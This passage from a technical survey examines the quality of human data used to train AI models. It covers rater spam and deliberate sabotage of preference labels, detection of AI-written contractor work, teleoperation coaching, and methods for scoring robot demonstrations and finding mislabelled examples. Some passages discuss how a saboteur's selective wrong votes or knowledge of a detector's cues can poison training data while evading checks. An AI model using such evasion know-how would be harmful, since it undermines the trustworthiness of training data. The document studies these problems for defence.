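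Origin matters because every per-teacher estimate assumes that one account is one person. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a market in accounts for AI training work, in which owners of American or European accounts hire someone in another country to do the tasks and split the wage with them. The error rate of such an account is an average over everyone who used it. One person's good record can then give another's answers more weight, which has the same effect as the saboteur's 190 correct verdicts, even if everyone involved is only trying to earn a living. Removed teachers may also come back. According to Landymore's summary, some of the people Scale AI caught submitting junk returned through a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from.

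That case is the best-documented account of spam at a data supplier, though most of it comes from one magazine's reading of leaked documents and from former contractors. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors to the Google programme submitted what the documents called spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT models. A former manager recalled receiving 800 spammers in one batch. There were too few people to track them all, and many got paid. Landymore also quotes Scale AI's reply that the story contained many inaccuracies and that safeguards removed spam before anything reached customers. Both accounts could be partly true, because the documents indicate that spam was entering the programme but not how much of it reached Google's models.

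### The contractors on OpenAI projects

Spam of this kind is now harder to spot, because a chatbot's answer reads like competent work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in 404 Media on 22 September that companies had removed contractors from OpenAI projects for using AI to do their work. He interviewed three anonymous contractors and saw internal documents, according to one of which some projects had more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work.

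A week earlier, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) had described one of these projects, in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticise the replies. OpenAI wants human judgement partly to make the model less sycophantic. If a contractor passes the job to a chatbot, any bias it shares with ChatGPT goes unflagged.

Reviewers who check the contractors' work are not allowed to use AI themselves, even for grammar or translation. Their written instructions forbid GPTZero and all other AI detectors as unreliable. They look instead for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast completion, and they are supposed to weigh these signs together rather than rely on one. At Scale AI, by contrast, supervisors had been advised to run entries through a detector called ZeroGPT.

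Banning detectors is sensible if they are as unreliable as claimed in the instructions. The precision arithmetic from the hidden tests applies to them too: among ten thousand people, a tool that wrongly flags 2% of honest workers would flag up to 200 of them. Stylistic clues have the same problem, and nobody has published how often the reviewers are right. Cox quotes one contractor saying that when colleagues post a suspicious example and ask whether it is AI, the answer is usually yes. But the colleagues are all looking at the same clues, and nobody may ever have learned the true answer. Mercor, the firm that employed two of the three contractors, said that it invests heavily in detection tools and removes people once it has confirmed a violation, but it did not say how it confirms one.

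A fourth contractor, who has worked for several AI companies, said they sometimes picked the worst response on purpose to sabotage the training, and at other times paid no attention and chose at random. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* reports that the contractor doubted this made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too.

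Other raters can correct one person's errors only if they rate the same pairs of answers. If three people rate each pair and each is right 80% of the time, independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. That falls to 80% if one of them chooses at random, and to 64% if that person always picks the worse answer. If only one person rates each pair, hundreds of other raters can't correct an error in that pair, although they do dilute its effect on the whole dataset. How much such errors distort a model trained on the ratings belongs under the screening of human comparisons.

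Constant sabotage is easier to deal with than selective sabotage. Given enough overlap with honest raters, the Dawid–Skene method would identify this person as nearly always wrong and reverse their votes. Someone who picks the worst answer half the time and guesses otherwise is right about 25% of the time, so their votes still carry some information when reversed, while pure guesses carry none. A rater who works honestly most of the time and sabotages a few chosen items is harder to deal with, though nothing in the admission suggests this person did that. The admission is one anonymous person's account of their own conduct, so it can't show how common either habit is.

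### Pay, time and instructions

Companies tend to blame bad data on individual misconduct. In a statement to 404 Media, Mercor stressed that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it enforces them. The workers' accounts suggest that working conditions also cause errors, even among people who are trying to do the job well.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on 15 interviews and a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Their median wage was $15 an hour. Among those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly got tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The union has an interest in such findings, and 160 people may not be typical of the workforce.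 Still, both problems can lead directly to bad labels. When the time limit is too short, even skilled people have to guess on the harder items, and no skill test given before the work starts will reveal this.

Some payment rules encourage poor demonstrations. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that workers in five countries said the platform Outlier mostly did not pay them for training and meetings. This means that reading a long guideline properly lowers a person's hourly earnings. The Los Angeles Times' *Why hundreds of people in L.A. are strapping cameras on their bodies* (2026) describes an assignment that paid $80 for two hours of filmed chores. Paying by length gives people a reason to do chores slowly, and a robot trained on the footage may learn to do them slowly too.

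Better pay alone would probably not fix this. *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Project Lily paid over $50 an hour, but a reviewer there complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. Changing guidelines also make the checks less reliable, because if the hidden items still have answers based on an earlier version, the people who read the update most carefully will fail them.

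Workers on other projects complain about not knowing the standard they have to meet. Bitter (2026), in *Uber & Google AI training contractors tell of long hours*, interviewed four people who had worked for Uber's AI training business. They said it paid more than similar jobs they had held, but complained of chaotic scheduling and opaque dismissals. Fortune (2023) quoted a worker who rated answers for Google and said that an automated system flagged people for taking too long. Google disputed this and said that the contracting firm, Appen, was responsible for performance reviews. If the worker was right, the system pushed people to work at a speed that reviewers on OpenAI projects now treat as a sign of cheating.

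None of these sources compares error rates under different pay or time limits, so the size of the effect is unknown. A collector could measure it fairly cheaply by giving randomly chosen teachers more time and comparing their scores on hidden items with the other teachers' scores.

### Feedback after each recording

Reviewers on OpenAI projects are instructed not to tell contractors why they are under suspicion, because people who know the clues can avoid leaving them. This secrecy is harmful when a teacher is honest but clumsy, since they will repeat a mistake that nobody has pointed out.

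Teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely to record demonstrations, mostly involves the second kind of problem. In *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026) built a system at Siemens that gives novices written advice after every episode. They tested it on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot, which operators controlled with a hand-tracking headset.

The system analyses the video and the robot's own measurements separately. Every 2.5 seconds, a vision-language model compares the latest frames with captioned images from an expert's demonstration and estimates which subtask is under way and how complete it is. With L subtasks, overall progress is (100 / L) × (subtasks already finished + fraction of the current one), so an operator halfway through the third of four is at 62.5. A sustained drop in progress, or repeated movement back and forth between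 subtasks, counts as an anomaly. The system uses the robot's measurements to score jerky motion, time spent near the limits of the robot's range, rapid opening and closing of the gripper, and stalling, with thresholds taken from expert demonstrations of the same task. A weighted average of these four scores gives a quality score from 0 to 10.

The system then identifies the subtask under way when each threshold was crossed, and a language model uses this to write feedback on what went wrong, where, and what to change. In several failed handovers, for example, it recommended gripping the object at its far end to leave room for the other hand.

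Narayanan and colleagues first checked the system against expert review of 100 episodes of one task, in which the robot places an object in a box. The system caught 24 of the 28 failures, a recall of 86%, and also flagged two successful episodes, for a precision of 92%. It missed failures mainly when something blocked the camera's view or progress was hard to judge by eye. This check tested how well the system spots failed episodes, which is easier than spotting successful ones that would teach a policy bad habits. The system did flag some successful episodes of that kind, such as a completed handover with both arms stretched almost to their limits, but there is no count of how many it missed.

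Advice arrived 43 seconds after an episode ended, or about 20 seconds after if the analysis began during the recording. An expert was faster, needing only 15 seconds per episode, but the system saves the expert's attention, which would be useful to a data collector with one expert and forty operators.

The pilot study had three novices. The table gives their averages on the second task, in which the robot passes an object from one hand to the other and drops it in a bin.

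| Operator | Feedback on this task | Success rate | Quality score | Major errors per episode | Time per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 67% | 8.2 | 2.0 | 45 s |
| 2 | No | 53% | 5.6 | 2.9 | 72 s |
| 3 | Yes | 87% | 9.4 | 1.4 | 51 s |

Operator 3 did best on every measure but speed. But only operator 3 received feedback, so the difference could be talent, and operators 1 and 2 differ from each other about as much as operators 1 and 3 do. The measures are also partly circular, because the system that coached operator 3 also produced the quality score and identified the errors, and an episode counted as a success if it had three errors or fewer. People who practise against a scoring system usually learn to score well on it. Only training a policy on the recordings would show whether better scores meant better data, and the study did not do this.

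The advice would also help a saboteur by revealing what the system detects. The quality score uses only the four movement measures, so an operator who smoothly and confidently puts the object in the wrong place could score highly. The vision-language model has to catch that error, and its judgement was the weaker part of the system when the camera's view was poor.

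## Scoring demonstrations from the recordings alone

After collection ends, an engineer may have only the recorded situations and actions to go on when deciding which demonstrations to keep. Training a policy and running it many times can show which demonstrations helped, but the runs take hours and can damage a real robot. Several methods avoid these runs by scoring every demonstration before policy training, so the engineer can discard the lowest-scoring ones and train on the rest.

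Recordings don't include a measure of their own quality, so each of these scores relies on a proxy, such as smooth motion, similarity to other recordings, steady progress or predictable actions. Different proxies detect different defects. A score can also perform very well in a test because it tracks something other than quality, most often the length of the recording.

### Smooth motion

Research on human movement gives some reason to expect good demonstrations to be smooth. When a practised person reaches for an object, the hand speeds up once and slows down once, and its path is close to the one with the least jerk, which is the rate of change of acceleration. Novices make many small corrections. The simplest score, mean jerk, is the average size, over the episode, of the third difference of the robot hand's position, x(t+3) − 3x(t+2) + 3x(t+1) − x(t). However, third differences amplify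 sensor noise, and even a good grasp involves an abrupt change of motion.

Kulkarni, Dhar and Cui (2026), in *Learning from the Best*, propose two replacements for jerk under the name RINSE. The first, spectral arc length (SAL), comes from rehabilitation medicine and uses only the hand's speed. A Fourier transform splits the speed trace into frequencies f₁, f₂ and so on, and L₁, L₂ and so on are the logarithms of their amplitudes. Then

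SAL = −Σ √((f_k − f_(k−1))² + (L_k − L_(k−1))²)

The sum is the length of a line drawn through the spectrum. When a motion consists of a few clean strokes, the spectrum falls steeply and the line is short. Hesitations add content at many frequencies, which makes the line long and jagged. A score closer to zero means smoother motion.

The second, trajectory-envelope distance (TED), splits the recorded path wherever the gripper opens or closes, fits a smooth curve to each piece, aligns the curve with the piece in time and averages the gap between them. The splits keep the jolt of a normal grasp from counting as a wobble.

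The theoretical case for filtering by smoothness splits a policy's expected squared loss into the policy's own error and the variance of the demonstrated actions in the same situation. No policy can reduce that variance, but an engineer can by removing shaky recordings. Each removal also leaves less data to learn from, so there is a best number to keep. In its simplest form, the argument assumes that shaky and steady operators aim at the same action on average, which holds for perturbations. Smoothness does not reveal a structural error such as moving smoothly to the wrong place and letting go, so Kulkarni and colleagues call smoothness necessary but not sufficient.

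Kulkarni and colleagues tested RINSE by training on only the smoothest recordings. On Transport, a two-armed robomimic task, the 50 demonstrations with the best SAL scores gave a success rate of 55%, against 39% for the full set of 300. On Square, neither score beat the full set's 76%, although TED came within a point of it using a sixth of the data. The test that best isolates the ranking used a real robot pushing a block. Policies trained on the 100 recordings with the best TED scores succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 68% for all 200 recordings and an average of 59% for random sets of 100. The advantage over the full set is uncertain because, with 25 trials per policy, it amounts to 22 successes against 17. The larger gap over random sets is more convincing. However, the researchers did not test the obvious alternative of keeping the shortest recordings.

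*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) ranks demonstrations by the total spectral power of the hand's position, which is the sum of the squared amplitudes at every frequency along all three axes. The paper treats lower power as a sign of a better demonstration, because jitter adds power at high frequencies. Scoring a robomimic task took ten seconds, compared with about five hours for DemInf, a method based on mutual information.

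The formula probably does not measure smoothness, though. The sum runs over all frequencies, and by Parseval's identity, a standard result about Fourier transforms, it equals

T × Σ ‖x(t)‖²

where T is the number of steps and x(t) the hand's position. The order of the positions makes no difference to this quantity. Shuffling the steps of a smooth reach would produce a violent jumble with exactly the same score. Length, on the other hand, matters a great deal. The same path at half speed has twice as many steps and about four times the power. Rescaling the positions or dividing by length would change this, but the published formula does neither.

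The score still ranked recordings well. When Sojib and colleagues used it to discard half of the robomimic data, the average operator label of what remained (3 for "better", 1 for "worse") was 2.53 on Can and 2.47 on Square, against 2.37 and 2.34 for DemInf and a best possible 2.67. They also had five older adults teach a robot arm to open a microwave, with 15 to 20 demonstrations each. Fine-tuning a general-purpose robot model on all of a person's demonstrations gave an average success rate of 15%. Keeping the best 60% by spectral power raised it to 38%, compared with 27% for DemInf. If the score mostly reflects length, these results are evidence that discarding a novice's longest recordings is a good filter that takes little compute. Sojib and colleagues compared their score with jerk and path length but not with a plain count of steps. They also limit it to natural human error, excluding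 deliberate attempts to fool the learner.

### What remains when durations match

The least skilled robomimic operators were also the slowest, so any score that grows with recording length will separate them from the "better" ones, whatever it was meant to measure. Bassi (2026), in *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, checked how much of the smoothness scores' apparent accuracy came from recording length. The table gives AUROCs. The "matched" columns use only recordings of similar duration, 140 to 175 steps on Can and 200 to 240 on Square. The last column uses only recordings of exactly 150 steps and tests whether the score separates successes from failures.

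| Score | Can, skill, all | Can, skill, matched | Square, skill, all | Square, skill, matched | Can, success, fixed length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 0.957 | 0.485 | 0.936 | 0.407 | 0.500 |
| SAL | 0.952 | 0.628 | 0.898 | 0.480 | 0.454 |
| TED | 0.558 | 0.359 | 0.663 | 0.557 | 0.376 |
| Mean jerk | 0.584 | 0.896 | 0.431 | 0.896 | 0.706 |
| Path length | 0.783 | 0.429 | 0.931 | 0.887 | 0.421 |

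Counting steps does slightly better than SAL on the full Can data, although SAL looks nearly perfect there. SAL depends on the length of the recording because its sum has one term for every frequency the recording can resolve. A longer recording resolves more frequencies, and each contains a little noise that lengthens the line. In a synthetic example, Bassi slowed a motion to half speed without making it less smooth. The slow copy scored worse on SAL than a version in which the arm came down, lifted, shifted sideways and came down again before grasping. Dividing SAL by the number of steps lowers its AUROC on Can from 0.952 to 0.582.

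Jerk changes in the opposite direction, also because of length. Halving the speed of a perfectly smooth motion divides its third differences by eight, so a slow operator scores as smoother just for being slow. When the durations match, this advantage disappears and the score reflects the operator's shakiness.

The matched groups are small. The Can group has 40 recordings, only seven of them from "worse" operators, and the 95% interval for SAL runs from 0.378 to 0.856. The argument depends more on the trend, since SAL fell and jerk rose on both Can and Square as Bassi narrowed the range of durations.

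Length is therefore a real sign of skill in these data. But an engineer could have got the same ranking as SAL by counting steps, and would then have known what the ranking meant and seen more clearly when to distrust it. In the robomimic set that pairs each correct placement with a can thrown out of the workspace, the successes take longer, so the number of steps has an AUROC of 0.194. All four motion scores also rank failures above successes there.

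Scoring a demonstrator's skill is also different from detecting whether a demonstration succeeded. Bassi's fixed-length test used 3,900 recordings of machine-controlled arms attempting the Can task, 18.4% of which succeeded. TED tended to score the failures better. In the pair Bassi examined most closely, the failed arm hovered in place while its gripper opened and closed, and a smooth curve can fit hovering almost perfectly. The successful arm made one large swing down to the can, which the curve could not fit. Jerk ranked the pair correctly because the large swing was gradual and the small hovering movements were abrupt.

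For each score, Bassi then kept the better-scoring half of these recordings and trained ten behaviour-cloning policies on it. Policies trained on the half selected by TED succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 36% for a random half. SAL and jerk both gave 33%, which is not clearly different from random. Training only on the 716 successes gave 89%, so the recordings did include enough good demonstrations to train a successful policy. Every score had appeared harmful with five training runs per condition, but with ten, only TED's deficit remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

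The result also depends on the policy. Bassi repeated part of the experiment with a diffusion policy, which produces a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from a random one. Selecting by jerk gave a success rate of 21%, against 12% for a random half. TED was still the worst at 9%, but with five runs the difference from random could have been chance. All the success rates were much lower than with the earlier policy, and Bassi suspects that the way the actions were encoded hurt the diffusion policy's performance.

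The comparison of skill tiers is stronger evidence against RINSE than the harm from TED. Bassi rebuilt TED from its published description, and a detail may differ from the original. Only Can has recordings of failures, and no human operator made the failed recordings used in the training test. Kulkarni and colleagues also state that RINSE is meant to be used after failures have been removed, so the harm from TED shows what happens when an engineer skips that step. In the comparison of skill tiers, every recording was successful, which is the setting RINSE is meant for, and SAL's advantage still disappeared when the difference in length did.

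### Unusual recordings

Outlier scores measure how much a recording differs from the others, without requiring a definition of good motion. An engineer first reduces each demonstration to a list of summary numbers, such as the mean, spread and maximum of each component of the action. An isolation forest then picks one of these numbers at random, splits the recordings at a random value, and keeps splitting the resulting groups in the same way. A recording unlike the others ends up alone after a few splits, while a typical one takes many. The score comes from the average number of splits over many such random trees. A more direct measure, the nearest-neighbour score, is the average distance from a recording to the few most similar ones, often five. A large distance suggests a bad demonstration.

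Both methods penalize rarity, so a good demonstration scores badly if it takes an unusual route. They also give a high score to a demonstration with a mistake that half of the operators make.

Outlier detectors can find only defects that show up in the summary numbers they are given. In Bedi's test with artificial defects, an isolation forest that used only actions had an AUROC of 0.97 on perturbations but 0.54 on early release. A nearest-neighbour score that also used the arm's positions reached 0.86 on early release. This makes sense because an arm that drops its object halfway can keep moving normally, and the error shows up in where the arm released the object.

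Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, found the length problem with these scores too. The task was to carry a bowl to a plate in a more realistic simulator, and 64 of the 80 demonstrations dropped the bowl early. At first, both the isolation forest and the nearest-neighbour score separated good from bad perfectly (AUROC 1.000). But the good recordings stopped when the bowl reached the plate, after about 325 steps, while the bad ones ran to the 500-step limit. When Bedi cut every recording to 324 steps, the AUROC fell to 0.712 for the nearest-neighbour score and to 0.440 for the isolation forest, which is slightly worse than guessing. After the drop, the arm finished its motion with hardly any gripper action, which made the bad recordings look less unusual than the good ones.

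Even these figures somewhat overstate how well the scores work, because Bedi fitted both scores to clean demonstrations. This required a trusted set, a small collection that somebody has already checked closely. A score fitted to the whole collection, in which 80% of the demonstrations were bad, would probably have rated dropping the bowl as normal.

Cutting recordings to a common length removes the confound but discards whatever happened after the cut. An easier precaution is to calculate the correlation between a score and the number of steps, which requires no quality labels. If the correlation is as high as SAL's 0.97 on Can, the engineer is mostly sorting by duration and can decide whether that is what they want.

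### Progress, step by step

Discarding a whole recording is wasteful when only part of it is bad. An operator who misses a grasp and then recovers has recorded a few seconds of error followed by a useful correction. *SCIZOR* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) filters out individual steps rather than whole recordings.

Their method trains a network on the dataset itself, without human labels, to look at two video frames and estimate how much time passed between them. The network chooses among five ranges, from under half a second to more than five seconds. SCIZOR then applies it to every two-second stretch of every demonstration:

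suboptimality = actual time − estimated time

If two frames taken two seconds apart show only as much progress as half a second of normal work, the stretch gets a penalty of 1.5, the difference in seconds, and the operator was probably fumbling or stuck. The method divides this penalty among the steps in the stretch and carries a decaying part of it over to later steps. Each step's final score is the average of its own penalty and the mean penalty for its recording, since a poor operator's other steps are more likely to be poor.

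A second filter removes stretches that are almost identical to another stretch in both video and action. This reduces repetition and has little to do with errors. On robomimic it deleted only 0.3% of the data, while the progress filter deleted 29.3%.

Zhang and colleagues report that their method improved on training with all the data by 5.4 percentage points on robomimic, 8.1 on Open X-Embodiment (a large collection of robot data), and 32.9 on Sirius-Fleet (1,500 real robot runs in which people stepped in to correct the policy). They chose the deletion thresholds that worked best on the first two datasets, so those gains are partly due to tuning. They did not use Sirius-Fleet to choose the thresholds, and the method deleted only 7.9% of its data. The method beat DemInf by 19.2 points on Sirius-Fleet but did not beat it on robomimic. This is probably because quality in robomimic varies mainly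 between operators, so scoring whole recordings works well, whereas quality in Sirius-Fleet varies within a single run.

Zhang and colleagues took 100 demonstrations that the progress filter had flagged from each of robomimic and Sirius-Fleet, and classified every flagged segment by eye. Most showed slow motion, failed manipulation or pauses. This is encouraging evidence about the filter's precision but not its recall, because nobody examined the segments it passed.

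SCIZOR relies on most of the data being good, since the network learns normal progress from whatever is most common. It also relies on the task advancing steadily, so stirring a pot or waiting for water to boil would look like dawdling. The score again depends largely on pace. An operator who briskly puts the object in the wrong bin may well appear to make normal progress, because most of the frames look like those of a correct demonstration.

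A newer method called PICKER uses an already trained policy, so it needs no separate predictor. *Policy-intrinsic Demonstration Curation* (2026) shows how to estimate the effect a demonstration would have on that policy from how similar the policy's internal representations of the observations are and how well its errors agree. Both come from running recorded observations through the policy, without moving a robot. On the LIBERO-100 and LIBERO-X benchmarks, PICKER's selections gave the highest average success of the methods compared. However, if the existing policy still makes large errors on the task, its representations and errors probably contain little information about which demonstrations are good.

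### Predictable actions

The DemInf method of Hejna and colleagues takes its measure of quality from information theory. A policy has to predict actions from situations, so DemInf favours demonstrations in which the situation reveals a lot about the action. The measure is the mutual information between situations S and actions A:

I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S)

H is entropy, the uncertainty about something before one sees it. For outcomes with probabilities p, it equals −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. H(A) is the uncertainty about the action when one knows nothing else, and H(A|S) is what remains after seeing the situation. Low H(A|S) means that the demonstrators act consistently. The formula includes H(A) because scoring consistency alone would favour a demonstrator who did the same thing every time.

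A simple example shows what this does and does not measure. An object appears on the left or right equally often, and the correct action is to reach towards it.

| Teacher | Uncertainty about the action | Uncertainty left after seeing the situation | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Wrong at random 20% of the time | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Always reaches left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
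| Always reaches the wrong way | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

Random mistakes lower the second teacher's score by almost three quarters. The last teacher, who is wrong every time, scores as well as the perfect one because the score measures how predictable a teacher's actions are, whether or not they are correct. Anyone who sees the object on the left can predict with certainty that this teacher will reach right.

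DemInf detects consistent errors somewhat better than the table suggests, because it scores each demonstration by its contribution to the mutual information of the whole dataset. One recorded step contributes log₂(p(a|s) / p(a)), where p(a|s) is how common the action is in that situation and p(a) is how common it is overall. Suppose that eight of ten teachers always reach the right way, two always reach the wrong way, and each direction makes up half of all reaches in the dataset. A correct reach then contributes log₂(0.8 / 0.5), or +0.68, and a wrong one log₂(0.2 / 0.5), or −1.32, which clearly separates the two bad teachers from the rest. If eight of the ten reach the wrong way, the scores swap, and the correct reaches get −1.32. The score therefore identifies the minority, whether that minority is mistaken, prefers another method, or is the only group doing the task properly. It also can't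 expose a consistent error in a situation that nobody else recorded, because there is no majority to compare it with.

With real robots nobody can look up these probabilities. Situations are camera images, actions are lists of continuous numbers, and no two steps are identical. Hejna and colleagues therefore estimate each step's contribution from its neighbours:

1. Train two variational autoencoders, one for situations and one for short sequences of actions. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and learns to rebuild the input from them. The variational kind also pushes these numbers towards a bell-shaped distribution, which makes distances between them more meaningful than distances between raw images.
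2. For each recorded step, find the distance ρ to its k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two steps is the larger of the distance between their situations and the distance between their actions.
3. Count the recorded situations within ρ, n_s, and the recorded actions within ρ, n_a.
4. Give the step the score −ψ(n_s + 1) − ψ(n_a + 1), where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm. Repeat this for several values of k and in random batches of the data, and average the results.

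If people act consistently, steps with similar situations also have similar actions, so a step's k nearest neighbours are close and few other situations lie within ρ. If people act differently in similar situations, the steps that match in both situation and action are farther away, and many other situations lie within ρ. With n_a = 99, raising n_s from 9 to 49 lowers the score from about −6.9 to −8.5. Only the order of the scores matters. A rare action has a small n_a, which also raises the score. This effect corresponds to H(A) in the formula.

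DemInf then limits extreme values to the 1st and 99th percentiles and averages over the episode, to avoid discarding useful steps that score low. On Square, even the "better" operators' steps score lowest around the grasp, because it is hard to predict exactly when the gripper will close. Deleting those steps would remove the part of the task that a policy most needs to learn. But averaging also hides brief errors, since one wrong action among 150 steps barely changes the mean. An error at the grasp is even harder to detect, because good recordings also score low there.

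Filtering with DemInf improved policies by 5–10% on robomimic. On the Square task, with camera images as input, it was the only method tested that beat training on all the data. Hejna and colleagues also recorded two real-robot tasks in which half of the demonstrations contained intentional mistakes, such as dropping the object, taking a long detour or moving jerkily. On the dish-rack task, DemInf's ranking matched the human quality labels exactly. On the harder task of putting a pen in a cup, training on the half that DemInf kept worked much better than training on a random half, but slightly worse than training on everything. This may be because even poor recordings help a policy learn to interpret its camera images. The deliberately bad recordings were also much longer than the good ones, so these two tasks do not show how well DemInf would detect bad recordings of normal length.

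Here too the benefit depends on the policy and the data. When Sojib and colleagues trained diffusion policies on robomimic's exact object positions, DemInf raised success from 91% to 100% on Can but only from 87% to 89% on Square. On Can demonstrations they collected from 15 untrained users, it raised success from 31% to 78%. They also report that earlier studies, including the one that introduced the rollout-based method CUPID, found only a weak link between DemInf's rankings and policy performance.

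Pauses can distort DemInf's scores because a stationary arm is easy to predict, so Hejna and colleagues recommend removing them first. Deleting a demonstration also changes the dataset on which the other scores depend, but recalculating them after every deletion would take too long, so the final selection may not be the best. Like RINSE, DemInf assumes that every demonstration completed the task. In the reaching example, checking whether the hand reached the object would expose the teacher who always goes the wrong way, but DemInf does not include that check.

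## Finding wrong labels by training a model and checking where it disagrees

Another way to find wrong actions is to train a model to predict the recorded action and list the recordings where its prediction differs. The technique comes mostly from work on mislabelled photographs, where each example has one label that is either right or wrong, so researchers can count how many wrong labels a method finds.

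This method relies on the order in which networks learn. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) found that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share, and memorise the exceptions later. Suppose 95 similar photographs of birds have the label "bird" and five have the label "dog". Early in training, the 95 dominate and the model predicts "bird" for all 100. Once the model fits the 95 well, they hardly change it, and the errors on the other five push it to memorise their labels. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) showed the same two stages in a simple linear model, so they are not unique to deep networks. The resulting rule of thumb, which *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls a cornerstone of many later methods, is that an example whose loss stays small is probably labelled correctly.

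Human mistakes fit this rule less well than random ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) compared the two at the same error rate and found that networks memorised the human mistakes more easily. People tend to mislabel ambiguous or misleading images, so their errors have a pattern that a network can learn. Tests with randomly flipped labels therefore probably overstate how well these methods work on human data.

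### Confident learning

The best-known method of this kind is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, released with free software called cleanlab. It works as follows:

1. Split the data into four parts, train a model on three of them and predict the labels in the fourth. Repeat until every example has predictions from a model that never saw it.
2. Set a threshold for each label, equal to the average probability the models give that label among the examples that carry it.
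3. Find each example's likely label, which is the one whose probability reaches its threshold. If several do, take the most probable. If none does, leave the example out of the count.
4. Count the examples in a table of given labels against likely labels. Those whose two labels differ are suspects.
5. Rank the suspects by the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label, lowest first.

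Here are eight hypothetical frames, each from a different recording of a robot carrying an object to a bin. The label is what the operator did with the gripper.

| Frame | Given label | Probability of "hold" | Probability of "release" | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hold | 0.96 | 0.04 | Hold |
| 2 | Hold | 0.93 | 0.07 | Hold |
| 3 | Hold | 0.90 | 0.10 | Hold |
| 4 | Hold | 0.69 | 0.31 | None |
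| 5 | Hold | 0.52 | 0.48 | Release |
| 6 | Release | 0.34 | 0.66 | Release |
| 7 | Release | 0.40 | 0.60 | Release |
| 8 | Release | 0.94 | 0.06 | Hold |

The threshold is 0.80 for "hold" (the average of 0.96, 0.93, 0.90, 0.69 and 0.52) and 0.44 for "release". "Release" has the lower threshold because the model is less confident about it, as it often is with rarer labels. Frame 5 is a suspect because of this lower threshold, even though "hold" is its more probable label.

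| | Likely hold | Likely release |
|---|---|---|
| Given hold | 3 | 1 |
| Given release | 1 | 2 |

The top row includes only four of the five "hold" frames, so the method multiplies it by 5/4. The estimated number of errors is then 1.25 + 1 = 2.25 out of eight, or 28%. Frame 8 ranks first with a margin of −0.88, and frame 5 ranks second with +0.04.

Suppose the engineer watches both flagged frames. In frame 8, the gripper opens when it is only halfway to the bin, which is a real error. In frame 5, the object is already over the bin, and the operator waited a moment before letting go. One of the two flags is correct, so precision is 50%, but the real error is ranked first.

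Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every error exactly under certain conditions. One condition is that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true label, not the particular example. Demonstrators violate this condition because they make more errors on difficult grasps and in awkward positions.

The method is useful but far from exact. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it had a precision of 67% and a recall of 86% when 20% of the labels were wrong. On ImageNet, a much larger set, people checked a random sample of 500 flagged images and found a problem with 58%. The problems included plain errors, overlapping categories, and images showing several objects.

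The estimated error rate can also be too low. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tested confident learning on two datasets. Confident learning estimated an error rate of 34.7% on CIFAR-100N, where the true rate was 41.3%, and 4.1% on CIFAR-10H, where the true rate was 5.2%.

### Watching the loss during training

Held-out predictions matter because a large network can eventually fit any label. If frame 8 were in the training data, a fully trained model might give "release" a probability close to 1, and the error would not appear on the list. Holding examples out prevents this but requires several training runs, each on less data.

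A solution that takes less compute is to record the model's predictions throughout a single training run, including the early stage before memorisation. Dataset cartography, as *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) describes it, averages the probability the model assigns to the given label over all passes through the data. It also counts how often the model misclassifies an example it had previously classified correctly.

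Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, use the margin instead of the probability. A classifier gives each label a raw score, z, before converting the scores to probabilities. The area under the margin (AUM) is

AUM = average over training of (z for the given label − highest z for any other label)

A picture of a bird with the wrong label gets a low AUM because training on correctly labelled birds raises its "bird" score. A correctly labelled picture of an unusual bird can also get a low AUM. On CIFAR-100 with 40% of the labels wrong, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative AUM, so zero would be a poor cut-off.

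To find a better AUM cutoff, Pleiss and colleagues assign a random sample of the data to an invented class. The model can fit these deliberately mislabelled examples only by memorising them. The researchers treat any other example as mislabelled if its AUM is no higher than the sample's 99th percentile. They stop training about halfway, before the model has memorised much, then do a second run with a different sample to check the examples used in the first. Precision and recall were both at least 90% when there were many random errors. The method did worse when there were few errors and many classes.

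*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many combinations of these approaches on image and tabular data. No method was best in every case, but the most reliable was a margin calculated from probabilities averaged over a single training run. Held-out predictions consistently helped only in confident learning. The benchmark let every method flag exactly as many examples as there were errors, a number that an engineer with real data would not know.

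### What changes with demonstrations

Confident learning can be applied to the gripper, which is either open or closed, but most robot actions are continuous, so no table can list them all. For these actions, the natural alternative to looking for wrong labels is to look for large distances between the predicted and recorded actions.

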